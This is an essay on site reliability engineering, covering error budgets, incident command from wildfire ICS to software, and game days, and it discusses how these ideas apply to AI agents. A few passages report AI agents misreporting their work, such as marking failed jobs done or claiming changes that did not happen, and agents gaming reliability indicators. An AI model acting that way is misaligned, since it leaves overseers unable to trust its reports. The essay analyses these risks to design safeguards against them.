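| Burn rate above | Long window | Short window | Budget spent over long window | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page the on-call engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page the on-call engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |

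Thirty days contain 720 hours, so a burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget, and a burn rate of 6 for six hours uses 36 ÷ 720, or 5%. An alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows. The long window filters out brief problems that use little of the budget, and the short one makes the alert stop soon after the errors do. In a complete outage, the one-hour average crosses its threshold after about 52 seconds.

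The method needs plenty of traffic. A service that receives ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% objective can fail only seven requests in 30 days, so a single failure uses 13.9% of the error budget and pages someone. (The burn rate for that hour is 100, an error rate of 10% divided by a budget of 0.1%, though Google gives it as 1,000.) Google suggests generating artificial requests, monitoring several small services together, or lowering the objective.

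With a very high objective such as 99.999%, a complete outage would exhaust the budget before the alert reached anyone. The team therefore has to make such an outage very unlikely, for instance by releasing each change to 1% of users first. If the change then fails completely for those users, the budget lasts 43 minutes instead of 26 seconds.

### The dispute over releases

Google judged its developers largely on how quickly they released features, and its SREs on how reliable the service was. Each group also lacked information the other had, since developers knew how much work a change had taken and SREs knew how the service was behaving. They argued about how much to test, how often to release, and how long to try a new version on a few users. Most teams reached a compromise, but nobody could show that it was a good one rather than a result of who negotiated better.

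Under an error budget, product managers set the objective and the monitoring system measures performance against it. Developers may release as long as some of the budget remains. Suppose they want to skip a week of testing on a photo service. If the service has used a tenth of its quarterly budget, the SREs have little reason to object. If it has used nine-tenths, a bad release could block the launch the developers care about most, so they are likely to ask for the testing themselves. Network failures also count against the budget, even though the developers did not cause them, because Google wants everyone to share responsibility for uptime. According to Google, the system works only if the SREs have the authority to stop a launch.

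Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, shows how a team might write down its rules, using a mobile game as the example. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its objective. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem with at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what it requires. Thurgood writes that changes account for roughly 70% of outages, and that the freeze is not meant as a punishment.

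Google Cloud (2018) describes stopping all releases as the usual response to a series of bad releases, but also as a last resort. In one scheme it describes, SREs block releases if the 30-day error budget is used up and nobody has found the root cause, and they escalate to senior executives if the 90-day budget is also used up. Finished changes pile up during a freeze, so the next release may be larger and harder to diagnose, a drawback the error budget does not measure. A freeze also does little about outages unrelated to a release.

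Neither Google's chapter nor Thurgood's policy gives figures on how often teams freeze releases or whether their services become more reliable afterwards. A budget plausibly makes the argument shorter and less personal, but it may also shift the argument to what the target should be. Google says that a team that has trouble launching features may decide to loosen its objective.

### Chubby's planned outages

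Chubby is a service that other Google programs use to coordinate. For example, several machines can use a Chubby lock to decide which one takes charge of a job. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains that Chubby also stores small amounts of data, and that its designers cared more about availability than speed. The global version, which has copies in different regions, failed so rarely that engineers elsewhere at Google began to build services that could not run without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and users often noticed.

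Google's SREs responded by making Chubby less reliable. If real failures in a quarter had not brought its availability down to the target, they took it offline on purpose. Engineers who had assumed that Chubby would always be available discovered the mistake fairly soon, while it was still easy to correct. Google concludes more generally that users depend on the performance they get, whatever the published objective.

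Chubby's planned outages are one of the few places where an error budget fits the safety literature well. Cook argued that people need some experience of failure to keep a system safe, and the outages gave Chubby's users that experience in small doses. But they prepared users only for Chubby being unavailable, not for it wrongly giving the same lock to two machines.

### Permitted failure and normalization of deviance

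High-reliability organizations treat small failures as warnings, whereas *Google SRE Book*, a set of reading notes on Google's 2016 book, describes an outage as an expected part of innovation. A team with an error budget can let 1,000 failed requests pass without investigating any. Much of the difference comes from volume, because nobody could investigate every failed request as carefully as a carrier crew investigates a wrong arresting-gear setting. But a few of those failures may be early signs of something serious, and the budget does not show which ones. Thurgood's 20% rule requires postmortems only for large incidents. If his service received a million requests in four weeks, an incident in which 190 of them failed would not require one.

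An error budget offers some protection against normalization of deviance, much as Google's fixed triggers for postmortems do. The team sets its standard before failures happen, and a monitoring system counts them, so an outage still uses up some of the budget even if everyone has got used to it.

Google lets developers take more risks when plenty of the error budget is left. NASA reasoned similarly after each safe return of the space shuttle, but the reasoning is better for a web service, because a good record justifies taking more risk only with failures that are common enough to measure. A million requests give a good estimate of a service's failure rate. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and 24 successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of disaster as high as 12% per flight.

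An error budget therefore limits drift in what it measures, as long as the target stays fixed. A team that loosens the objective whenever it misses it is formally normalizing deviance. Other kinds of drift do not show up in the budget. Brooker (2014), who applied Rasmussen's model to software, highlights Rasmussen's warning that layers of defense tend to decay under pressure to save money. The remaining layers hide the decay, so safety can get much worse before there is an accident. For example, a company could stop testing its backups for a year without causing any requests to fail.

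In *SRE, CSE, and the safety boundary*, Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about safety research, uses Rasmussen's model to compare SRE with cognitive systems engineering, a field that psychologists such as Hollnagel and Woods developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Hochstein, who describes himself as an outsider to both fields, thinks SREs ask how to stay away from the accident boundary and what to do after crossing it. Cognitive systems engineers study what happens close to the boundary, when people are short of time and attention, because that is where they can see how people keep a system working. Error budgets fit his description of SRE, because if an engineer notices a bad setting at 2 a.m. and corrects it just in time, the budget is unchanged and the team may never discuss how she did it.

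### Rare catastrophes

Hochstein objects more directly in *Error Budgets and the Legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (2021). He claims that large incidents cost organizations much more than small ones, and that error budgets do not help reduce the risk of large ones. Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, argued in 1931 that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones, which is true only if they have the same causes. For example, a team that halves its failed requests by speeding up slow database queries does not reduce the risk of someone running a command that deletes the database.

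In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024), Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, the founder of Google's first SRE team, describe a 2021 outage that supports Hochstein's point. Google had a program that reduced a service's allowance of computing resources if the service consistently used less than it had. The program received a wrong figure for one critical service and calculated an allowance far below what that service was using. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could intervene, but it did not notify anyone that the cut was pending. The cut then caused a significant outage. An error budget for the service would have given no warning during those weeks, because the cut had not yet caused any failures.

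Defenders of error budgets point out that alerts on slow burn rates catch some problems while they are still developing, and that a release freeze reduces the number of changes, which cause most outages and presumably some of the large ones. Neither measure helps with a danger that has produced no errors yet, and the better reply is that teams should use something else for such dangers. Falzone and Treynor Sloss accept this. They think error budgets worked well for websites that kept little data of their own, but that Google's products now carry risks of losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data. They call these "error budgets of zero".

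To prevent such losses, Google has adopted System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Engineers list the actions that each part of a system can take, ask when each action would be dangerous, and look for ways it could happen. For the resource program, they would ask what happens if it receives a usage figure that is too low. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios, with each analysis taking only engineer-weeks of work. They do not say how many of these scenarios would have led to outages, so it is hard to know how much the method prevents. But unlike an error budget, it covers dangerous conditions that exist before any user has suffered.

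### Measuring an agent's decisions

A monitoring system can usually detect a failed web request from its error code. Google says that correct answers matter in every system, but that SREs are usually not responsible for them because correctness often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. When an AI agent runs operations, the quality of its decisions becomes the main thing to measure. If the agent restarts the wrong server, the restart command still succeeds, so someone has to know what the right decision was before they can count the mistake.

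If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, such as restarting servers, changing settings and closing tickets, and the company sets an objective of 99.9%, ten of those actions can be bad. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% were bad, a reviewer would need to check a random sample of about 3,000 actions and find nothing wrong with any of them. At five minutes each, this would take 250 hours.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the good actions, a full review would report about 100 good actions as errors, along with the ten real errors. The company would conclude that it had used about eleven times its error budget when it had exactly met its objective. Using a second model as the reviewer would reduce the labor but could have the same problem.

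For some actions, engineers can use evidence that is easier to collect, such as whether errors stopped after a restart, how often a colleague undid a change, and how many closed tickets customers reopened. These measures arrive late and miss mistakes that nobody has noticed, so they give only a minimum count of bad actions. They may still be more useful than an elaborate score that nobody has checked against actual outcomes.

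The case for tolerating a fixed rate of failure is also weaker for AI agents. Google can ignore a tiny share of failed page loads because users can't tell them from faults in their phones or networks, and can try again. If an agent closes a customer's account by mistake, the customer will not confuse the error with a network fault.

### Copies of one model

If a company runs hundreds of agents on the same model, they are exposed to common-mode failure, in which many components fail together because they share a cause. Suppose the company moves all its agents to a new version that misreads a date format and causes errors in 2% of their actions. Out of 10,000 actions a month, 200 are bad, which is 20 times the budget of 10. At a burn rate of 20, the monthly budget runs out in 36 hours, after about 500 actions. Human operators could also make the same mistake together if they all followed the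 same faulty instructions, but they would not normally all start misreading dates at once.

Having one copy of a model check another's work may not help much. If a worker and a checker each went wrong on 2% of cases independently, both would go wrong on 0.04%, or four actions in 10,000, which is within the budget. If they share the defect, the checker could approve all 200 of the worker's errors in those 10,000 actions. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends using different models for critical work, or verifying that the agents fail independently. Verification is still wise when the models come from different companies, since those companies train on much of the same text.

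Agents that depend on one provider can also become unavailable together. In *Life comes at you fast*, Hochstein notes that an Anthropic outage of about an hour and a half left the coding agent Claude Code with "one nine" of availability (less than 99%) over 60 days. It still had two nines over 90 days, so such figures depend heavily on the period measured. If a company's operations agents all used one provider, a similar outage could make them all unavailable during an incident.

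A shared defect can at least be found with a modest review. If 2% of actions are bad, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Such a sample, taken weekly, could not confirm an objective of 99.9%, but it would probably show if a new model was much worse than the old one. The company could then return every agent to the old version at once.

### Speed, irreversible actions and gaming

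A release freeze works only if people have time to impose it. A complete failure uses up a 30-day error budget in 43 minutes, which would already be short for a team that has to wake up, read the alert and agree on what to do. Even this figure is optimistic for agents, because it holds only if they keep acting at their usual pace. An agent stuck in a loop could make ten bad changes in a minute and use up the whole month's budget.

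Limiting how many changes an agent can make per minute would protect the service better than an alert. Testing each new model or prompt on a small share of the work would too, but low traffic is again a problem. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a month, a 1% trial covers only 100 of them, and a defect that spoils 2% of actions has a 13% chance of affecting none of those 100. The team would need a larger trial, or could replay old cases in a test system.

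Error budgets also count all bad actions equally, so closing a ticket too early uses as much of the budget as deleting the only copy of a customer's data. Google recognized a similar problem in ordinary services. In its example of a contacts application, a fault that hides some profile pictures is a nuisance, but a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another could justify taking the whole service down. Engineers could give serious errors more weight, but the budget would still take effect only after the damage. For irreversible actions, it makes more sense to withhold permission or require a person's approval beforehand.

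Anyone whose work depends on a number has a reason to improve it without improving reliability. Thurgood addresses one version of this by requiring the team to work on reliability if miscategorized errors would have broken the objective. Agents can also distort the count without intending to cheat. Suppose a new prompt tells the agent to look things up more often, and it performs 90,000 harmless lookups in addition to its 10,000 actions. If the company counts all of them, 99.9% now allows 100 bad actions instead of ten. The company should therefore count only actions that change something.

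The agent's own reports are also an unsafe basis for the count, because Xu and colleagues' agents consistently reported failed jobs as done. If developers train an agent to improve the indicator, they may reward it for avoiding difficult cases or passing them to people. Google's rule that a neutral third party should provide the measurement is both more important and harder to follow with agents.

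### Objectives for agents in 2026

Telukunta and colleagues propose an error budget for decisions, calculated with the usual formula, (1 − SLO) × the number of decisions. Invented or unauthorized actions, policy breaches and excessive costs count against it, as do ordinary failures. The remaining budget determines how much the agent may do alone. While plenty of the budget remains, the company widens the range of actions that need no approval. As the budget runs down, people review more of the agent's work, and once it is exhausted, the company stops widening that range.

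Tying an agent's autonomy to an error budget could settle a dispute similar to the one at Google, between managers who want to give agents more freedom and engineers who want to approve each change. But an unspent budget may only mean that nobody has detected the errors, in which case the rule would give the most freedom to the agents with the weakest monitoring. An agent's good record on restarting servers is also poor evidence that it can safely delete them. Telukunta and colleagues support their wider framework with three studies of public evidence, on reported agent failures, available tools and company deployments, but none of these studies tests whether tying autonomy to a budget reduces failures.

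*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring four parts of reliability, drawing on safety-critical engineering. An agent should behave the same way when it repeats a task (consistency), cope when conditions change (robustness), recognize when it is likely to fail (predictability), and do limited harm when it does fail (safety). The paper argues that researchers have to evaluate capability and reliability separately because more capable agents are not automatically more reliable.

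An error budget does not distinguish between these qualities. Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time would use up an error budget at the same rate, even if one has a 90% chance of success on every task and the other always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth. The measure pass^k gives the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. For eight attempts, it is 43% for the first agent and averages 90% for the second. Engineers could make the second agent safe to use by giving the tenth kind of task to someone else.

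## Incident command, from wildfires to software outages

A burn-rate alert can page an engineer within a minute of a complete outage. But once ten people have joined the response and half of them don't know what is happening, someone has to decide who does what. Many software companies use an arrangement that California firefighters worked out in the 1970s, in which one person directs the response and leaves most of the repair work to others.

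### The California fires of 1970

Over 13 days in 1970, wildfires burned more than half a million acres of California, destroyed 700 structures and killed 16 people. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the fire agencies cooperated as well as they could but had trouble communicating and coordinating. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists the problems at the time: too many people reporting to one supervisor, agencies using different terms and incompatible radios, hardly any planning across agencies, and unclear objectives. More firefighters and engines would not have solved most of these problems, the worst of which was probably the unclear objectives.

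In 1971 Congress gave the Forest Service money to design something better. The service worked with two state agencies and the fire departments of the city of Los Angeles and three counties in a program called FIRESCOPE. The program produced the Incident Command System (ICS) and a second system for dividing crews and equipment between several fires. The agencies took until 1976 to agree on common terms and procedures. They used parts of ICS on real fires in 1978, and by 1981 the major fire agencies of Southern California were using it widely, increasingly for emergencies other than fires. According to the IBM Center for the Business of Government's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, the Department of Homeland Security asked emergency responders at every level of government to adopt ICS in 2004.

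### One commander and a structure that grows

Under ICS, each incident normally has a single incident commander, who sets the objectives and priorities and approves the plan. Everyone else has exactly one supervisor. Four sections can work under the commander. Operations fights the fire, planning tracks the situation and where everyone is, logistics supplies food, fuel and radios, and finance handles contracts and claims. The commander may also appoint officers for public information, liaison with other agencies, and safety. The safety officer has authority to stop unsafe acts.

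Few incidents need all these people. At a small fire, the first officer to arrive may do everything. As the fire grows, the commander hands off one function after another, then closes the positions as the work runs out. The commander adds a layer of supervisors when too many people would otherwise report to one person. The usual guidance for this limit, known as the span of control, is three to seven people, with five as the ideal. With five people under each supervisor, three layers below the commander hold 155 people.

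Command often has to change hands, because fires outlast shifts and more senior officers arrive. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, and everyone learns who is now in charge. A commander's deputy must have the same qualifications and be ready to take over at any time. FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, describes senior officers who skip the handover. They arrive, correct the commander over the radio and give orders directly to crews, who then have two commanders. Information can also be lost in a handover. In 1990 the sociologists Dennis Wenger, E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes reviewed eight disasters and argued that this happened each time authority passed to a new officer.

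There is little empirical research on how well ICS works. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, which draws on urban search and rescue, calls it a partial solution. It works best when its users already belong to one community, when the demands on them are routine, and when few new groups and ways of working emerge during the disaster. A company's own engineers usually meet the first condition, but the outages that most need a commander are often not routine.

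### How a fire department combined structure with improvisation

Fire departments use a hierarchy with written procedures to deal with fires that change by the minute, even though such a structure ought to adapt slowly. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers who began the Berkeley studies, and Gregory Bigley examined this puzzle in a 2001 study of one fire department's use of ICS. They built their explanation from what they found in the department instead of starting with a hypothesis to test, and they identified three factors.

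Officers could change the response structure very quickly. They added positions as an incident grew and moved people between roles as the work changed. Decisions could pass to whoever had the relevant expertise while the official chart stayed the same, in line with the HRO principle of deference to expertise. If an approach failed, the commander could pull everyone back and reorganize the response from the beginning.

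The department also allowed improvisation. Firefighters could use a tool in a way its maker never intended, or depart from a standard procedure, as long as they served the commander's objectives and did not endanger other crews. The third factor was the work people put into understanding the situation. A commander had to form a picture of the whole incident, keep it current and pass it on to a successor. Each crew needed a detailed picture of its own part and enough knowledge of the whole to see how that part fitted in.

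Bigley and Roberts studied a single department and did not compare it with a less reliable one. Still, their study makes it hard to dismiss ICS as mere bureaucracy. They also warn, and FireRescue1 repeats, that leaders who fill every position on the ICS chart out of habit can leave too few people to fight the fire.

### Incident roles at software companies

Brent Chapman helped bring the system into software. In the training course *Incident Command for IT*, he says he had been a search-and-rescue pilot, an incident commander and an emergency dispatcher. As an SRE at Google, he persuaded senior managers to strengthen and standardize how the company handled incidents, and he created the system it uses, Incident Management at Google. Incident command's origin in emergency services is therefore much better documented than any such origin for Google's postmortems.

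Google's 2016 book divides the work into four roles:

- *Command.* The incident commander keeps the overall picture, assigns the other roles and holds any role not yet assigned.
- *Operations.* The operations lead and that person's team diagnose and repair the fault. Nobody else may change the system during the incident.
- *Communication.* One person sends regular updates to colleagues and customers, and often keeps the shared incident document up to date.
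- *Planning.* One person looks after longer-term matters, such as filing bugs, arranging handovers and recording temporary changes so that someone can undo them later.

The rule that only operations may change the system is meant to prevent a common way of making an outage worse. An engineer outside the response tries an idea without telling anyone, changing the system while others are still trying to understand it.

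Suppose orders begin to fail at a food delivery company at 4:10 p.m. Priya, the engineer on call, sees that about a third are failing and declares an incident. At first she holds all four roles. By 4:25 three teams have joined, so she makes Marcus the operations lead, asks Lena to handle communication and gives planning to Tom.

An engineer from the maps team suggests restarting the order queue. He takes the idea to Marcus, who refuses because a restart would discard several hundred orders that his team hopes to recover. Lena posts an update every half hour and takes a call from a vice president who would otherwise have called Priya. Marcus switches off discount codes to reduce the load. Tom records the change, notices that Priya's shift ends at 6, and finds Jonas to replace her.

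At 5:45 Priya telephones Jonas, who has read the incident document. She tells him what is failing, which explanations the team has ruled out, that discount codes are off, and that he must decide by 6:30 whether to stop taking orders. Then she tells him he is now the incident commander and asks whether he accepts. She stays on the line until he says yes, and Lena announces the change to everyone. At 6:20 Marcus's team finds and corrects a faulty setting in the payment service. Jonas asks Tom for his list, has discount codes switched back on, and sends people home.

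If Priya had simply logged off at 6, the team might not have noticed for some time that nobody was going to make the 6:30 decision. If Jonas had started giving instructions without an announcement, some people would have followed him and others would have waited for her.

### The cost of coordination

Laura Maguire, a researcher who worked with the SNAFUcatchers consortium, made the main case against relying on a single commander in a 2019 article for ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners. She begins with a real outage in which a user asked in a community chat at 9:22 a.m. whether anyone else was getting errors, and an on-call engineer opened an incident in the same minute. A minute later, five responders were checking logs and dashboards. In under seven minutes, they had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. By the tenth minute, the group had grown to ten, warned users,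 and opened tickets with the support teams of three other services.

Coordinating an incident response is itself work. To bring in one more expert, somebody has to notice that the team needs help, decide which skill is missing, find someone awake who has it, contact that person and wait. Then somebody has to prepare a summary, grant access to the right tools and perhaps fix a microphone. These tasks are trivial on an ordinary day, so nobody designs for them, but in a fast-moving outage they fall on people who are already overloaded.

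Maguire argues that a commander in this situation has to follow the technical details closely enough to anticipate what comes next while also directing everyone else, and that these two jobs compete for the same attention. As the pace picks up, a commander who assigns every task falls behind events, and the others wait. Maguire accepts that a single commander can suit incidents that are slow, involve few people or follow a fairly predictable course, but in unusual incidents the commander becomes a bottleneck.

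Engineers who join an incident already under way need a briefing, which interrupts the people diagnosing the fault. Allspaw (2021) describes this as a trade-off for responders between concentrating on the fault and getting help up to speed. Experienced engineers often move to a private channel where they can think, and everyone in the main channel loses track of their progress. Maguire named this habit the Allspaw-Collins effect, after the two engineers who first noticed it (Surfing Complexity, 2023). Postmortems tend to describe these side channels as a breach of procedure, and companies then try to ban them. Maguire considers them a sensible response to an overloaded main channel. She would let small groups split off and make sure their findings reach everyone else.

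Maguire also found that responders do much of the coordinating themselves. In *Adaptive Choreography & other tales of the secret lives of SREs* (2020), she gives examples of what they say to one another, such as "I'm checking the logs" and "I'm going to kill the jobs." These remarks let colleagues adjust their own work without waiting for an instruction. NASA's mission control does something similar on a larger scale. Off-duty controllers can listen to the voice channels during a crisis, so they already know most of what has happened when somebody needs them. In *How Many Is Too Much?*, Maguire concluded that her conference audience would probably want to "rethink the need for an Incident Commander."

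Her evidence comes from close study of real incidents, a method that is good for finding work people do without noticing it but poor for testing whether teams without a commander restore service sooner. The 2019 article doesn't make that comparison, and a simple one would mislead because the hardest outages tend to have both overloaded commanders and long repair times. Engineers who coordinate fluidly may also be able to do so because they have worked together for years, and three teams that have never met could find it much harder.

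### The case for keeping a commander

Defenders of incident command can point out that a commander who assigns every task is doing the job badly. In the delivery outage, Priya never told Marcus's engineers which logs to read. ICS limits the span of control so that the commander deals with only a few leads. Bigley and Roberts found that authority moved to experts while the organization chart stayed the same. The IBM Center for the Business of Government calls ICS a "hierarchical network" and credits it with remarkable success when responders use it appropriately.

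In a parallel from hospitals, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues studied teams that resuscitate patients in an emergency trauma center in *Dynamic Delegation*. Senior leaders repeatedly handed the active leadership role to more junior members and took it back, sometimes in quick succession. The researchers concluded that this helped the teams perform reliably and trained the juniors. The hierarchy stayed in place throughout, so a junior doctor could lead with someone ready to step in.

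Maguire's later work is closer to this position. In *An Organizational Response to Incidents*, Maguire (2023) observes that most people in a response under ICS are followers, while companies focus on selecting and training commanders. She recommends improving the whole group. Her slides for the talk show the usual chart of commander, operations, communications and planning, plus an irate vice president who takes up the commander's attention.

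The two sides disagree less than the conference slogan suggests. A few decisions need one owner, such as whether to shut a service down, which of two conflicting repairs goes first, and what to tell customers. Diagnosis mostly doesn't need a single owner, and a commander who tries to run it will slow it down. It is hard to notice during an outage that it is no longer routine and that the commander should give up control, and neither side offers a reliable test for this.

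A well-run incident process also has an unexpected side effect. According to *When declaring an incident becomes everyone’s favorite workaround*, from Chapman's consulting firm, Great Circle Associates, staff declare incidents to jump another team's queue or to get people from several teams together at short notice. The firm recommends giving them an easier way to do both, because otherwise engineers will learn to ignore declarations, including the ones that matter.

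### Orchestrators compared with commanders

Software that runs several AI agents on one task usually has an orchestrator, a program or model that splits up the task, gives each agent a piece and combines the results. The orchestrator would have the incident commander's place on an organization chart, and it performs two of the commander's functions, assigning work and putting the results in order.

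Some of the coordination effort Maguire describes shrinks when the responders are agents. An orchestrator can start another agent in seconds, without checking who is available. The new agent can read the whole incident record without interrupting anyone, as long as the record isn't longer than the model can handle. An orchestrator also doesn't need a span of control of five, but it still has a limit. If fifty agents report at once, it has to read fifty reports or work from summaries, which may leave out important details.

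Stopping work is harder. On an aircraft carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor can halt operations, and at a fire the safety officer can, but in a typical orchestrated system each agent reports only to the orchestrator, often only when it has finished. Suppose that in the delivery outage one agent is about to restart the order queue while another has just found the unprocessed orders in it. The second agent can only report to the orchestrator, which may not read the report until the restart is over. Engineers could let every agent set a halt flag and have the restart command check the flag before it runs. That would be safer than an instruction in the prompt, which an agent can overlook. They would also have to decide who may clear the flag, since an agent that halts work too readily could prolong the outage.

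Agents also need a shared picture of the incident, because they do not overhear one another as people in a control room do. Each works from what the orchestrator passed to it, which may be out of date by the time it acts. The remedy is a single record, much like Google's incident document, that every agent reads before it changes anything. Commands should write to the record automatically, because agents sometimes report changes that did not happen. Reading the record before every step would take time and money, so a company might require it only before changes and not before each look at a log.

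An orchestrator also cannot count on getting explanations as varied as the eight that people proposed in seven minutes. Those people had different jobs and memories, while eight copies of one model, given the same logs, could easily all propose the same explanation. Giving each agent different evidence might help.

### Trials of multi-agent incident response

There is little experimental evidence on whether dividing an incident among agents improves the response. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports 348 trials, all on one imaginary outage. In that outage, a company has released version 2.4.0 of its login service, and 45% of login requests now fail. The right response is to roll back to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections.

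The trials had three conditions of 116 runs each. In the first, a model received one prompt for the cause, the repair and the risks together. In the second, the same model received three prompts in turn, the first for the cause, the second for a repair given that answer, and the third for the risks of that repair. The "agents" were these three prompts, and the coordinator was ordinary code that passed the text along. The third condition represented a person reading dashboards, but had no human participants. Drammeh simulated a time of about two minutes from practitioners' estimates and gave the condition a score of zero for recommendations.

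A program scored each response:

- Decision quality = 0.4 × validity + 0.3 × specificity + 0.3 × correctness

Drammeh counted a score above 0.5 as actionable. All 116 runs with three prompts passed, with a score of 0.692. The 115 runs with a single prompt averaged 0.403, and only two passed. Both methods took about 40 seconds. Drammeh left out one single-prompt run that took 67 minutes.

Much of this large gap comes from the scoring. Every response counted as fully valid and so started with 0.4. A proposed action earned full marks for specificity if it contained a version number or a recognized command. Its correctness score depended on how many words it shared with the reference answer. By these rules, "rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" and "do not rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" would both score 0.85.

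The comparison was also uneven. The repair prompt included instructions to be concrete and give version numbers, while the single prompt requested only specific commands. In the prompts Drammeh prints, the risk prompt lists 2.3.0 as the last stable version, but the single prompt doesn't include it. A fairer test would give both methods the same facts and instructions.

Drammeh presents the identical scores of the three-prompt runs as a reason to use the method in production, because a company could guarantee the quality of the recommendations. But the model's settings allowed its wording to vary, and the single-prompt scores did vary. The scoring may have missed differences between the three-prompt runs, or those runs may have produced nearly the same text 116 times, in which case they provide little more evidence than one run would.

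The study used TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Drammeh expects the gap to narrow with larger models and plans to test more scenarios and have 10 to 15 engineers rate the results. So far, the study supports only the claim that a model this small gives more specific advice when it gets one question at a time. It does not test incident command, because nothing changed during the simulated outage, no agent acted on the system, and there were no handoffs.

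### Agents in the commander's seat

Vendors have gone further than the research. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), published in December by the trade site SiliconANGLE, describes NeuBird Incident Command, a product that puts an AI agent in the commander's role and calls in people when it needs their judgment. The article is based on an interview with NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, at an Amazon conference where SiliconANGLE's video studio was a paid media partner. Ramakrishnan said that some customers received millions of alerts a day before they signed up, and one had a chat channel of 900 people just for sorting incidents. He gave no figures on how often the agent is right or how much sooner its customers recover.

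He claimed the agent could find a security patch, build it and help release it in "milliseconds to seconds," subject to the customer's approvals. A person could not read and approve a patch that quickly, so either the figure leaves out the wait for approval or the approval is automatic. A customer should find out which before relying on the figure.

Ramakrishnan also complained that engineers on incident calls try to prove their innocence when they should be looking for the cause. Putting an agent in charge would not change that, because the engineers are defending themselves against blame from their managers. Blameless postmortems address that fear directly and cost less than an agent.

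The handover is the weakest point of such a design. Under ICS, a deputy has the commander's qualifications and can take over at any time. If the agent calls a person only when it is stuck, that person arrives without knowing what has happened, and may be out of practice because the agent has handled all the easier incidents. The agent can supply a summary, but if it has misunderstood the outage, so will anyone who relies on the summary. Priya could tell Jonas which explanations the team had ruled out and how sure she was, but if an agent said how sure it was, that would be harder to trust.

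A company could borrow the deputy role from ICS and assign a qualified engineer to follow each serious incident from the start, with direct access to the logs and the power to take command without the agent's consent. The handover would need to be as explicit as the one at 5:45, with the agent losing its permission to make changes the moment the engineer accepts. Otherwise the engineer and the agent could both issue commands to the same system. Because an engineer would still have to be awake, this would reduce the savings that make an agent attractive to a shrinking team.

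## Game days at Amazon and Google

An engineer who has never led the response to a serious outage will probably do it badly the first time. Fire departments reduce this problem with drills, and in the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, began running drills at Amazon in a program he called GameDay. Software companies now use "game day" for any planned exercise in which people respond to a simulated or deliberately caused failure.

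### Robbins's exercises at Amazon

As Amazon's site grew, its failures became larger and more complicated. Robbins thought the company could either spend whatever it took to make its equipment more reliable, or accept that equipment fails and practice coping with it. A few big outages around that time made people receptive to the second option.

Each exercise began with briefings for the whole company. Robbins told staff to expect something like the destruction of a data center, but not which one or exactly when, and they usually had a few months to find and remove weak points. Then the organizers cut the power to a building and let its systems fail. For one exercise, Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute script for a fire, and organizers posing as facilities workers phoned the operations staff with updates. Some drills also shut down the monitoring that teams needed to see what was wrong. Robbins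 considered this a typical discovery, and a real fire could also have shut down the monitoring.

Much of the benefit probably came during the months of warning. Allspaw, who ran similar exercises at Etsy, thought the most valuable part was working out beforehand what could fail and how to keep it from hurting the business. A surprise drill measures people's readiness more accurately, but they fix fewer problems before it.

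Robbins took a rule from the fire service that one exercise is never enough, because the skills come only from regular drilling. In a 2011 talk, summarized in USENIX's *GameDay*, he advised companies to start with a small failure announced in advance and work up to whatever everyone was most afraid to turn off. He ended with Cook's point that people need experience with failure. The summary lists fewer failures and faster recovery among the benefits but gives no figures for either.

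### Google's annual disaster tests

Google's SREs founded the Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) program in 2006. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, it began with role-playing exercises. In a 2007 scenario, zombies took over a data center. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the program for many years, explained in Claburn's *Google Vs. Zombies* (2013) that zombies go after people, so the exercise tested the staff more than the machines.

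Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how Google's tests grew. At first the organizers asked only that each major team write a safe test, and some of the tests were not very useful. Later they took down the servers that manage Google's source code and found several critical functions that had no copy elsewhere. Then they simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by shutting down a real data center. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the organizers had disconnected the headquarters campus too. Login systems also failed, and most teams could not get into their workstations. Since nobody could work, everyone went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

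The earthquake also exposed failures of procedure. Offices elsewhere had to take over the on-call work, but the system for redirecting alerts to them was down. Google moved its approvals software to another site, but all the critical approvers were at headquarters and nobody else could change the list of approvers. Google also had a written plan for an emergency conference call. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. During another call, somebody put the line on hold, which played hold music to everyone on it.

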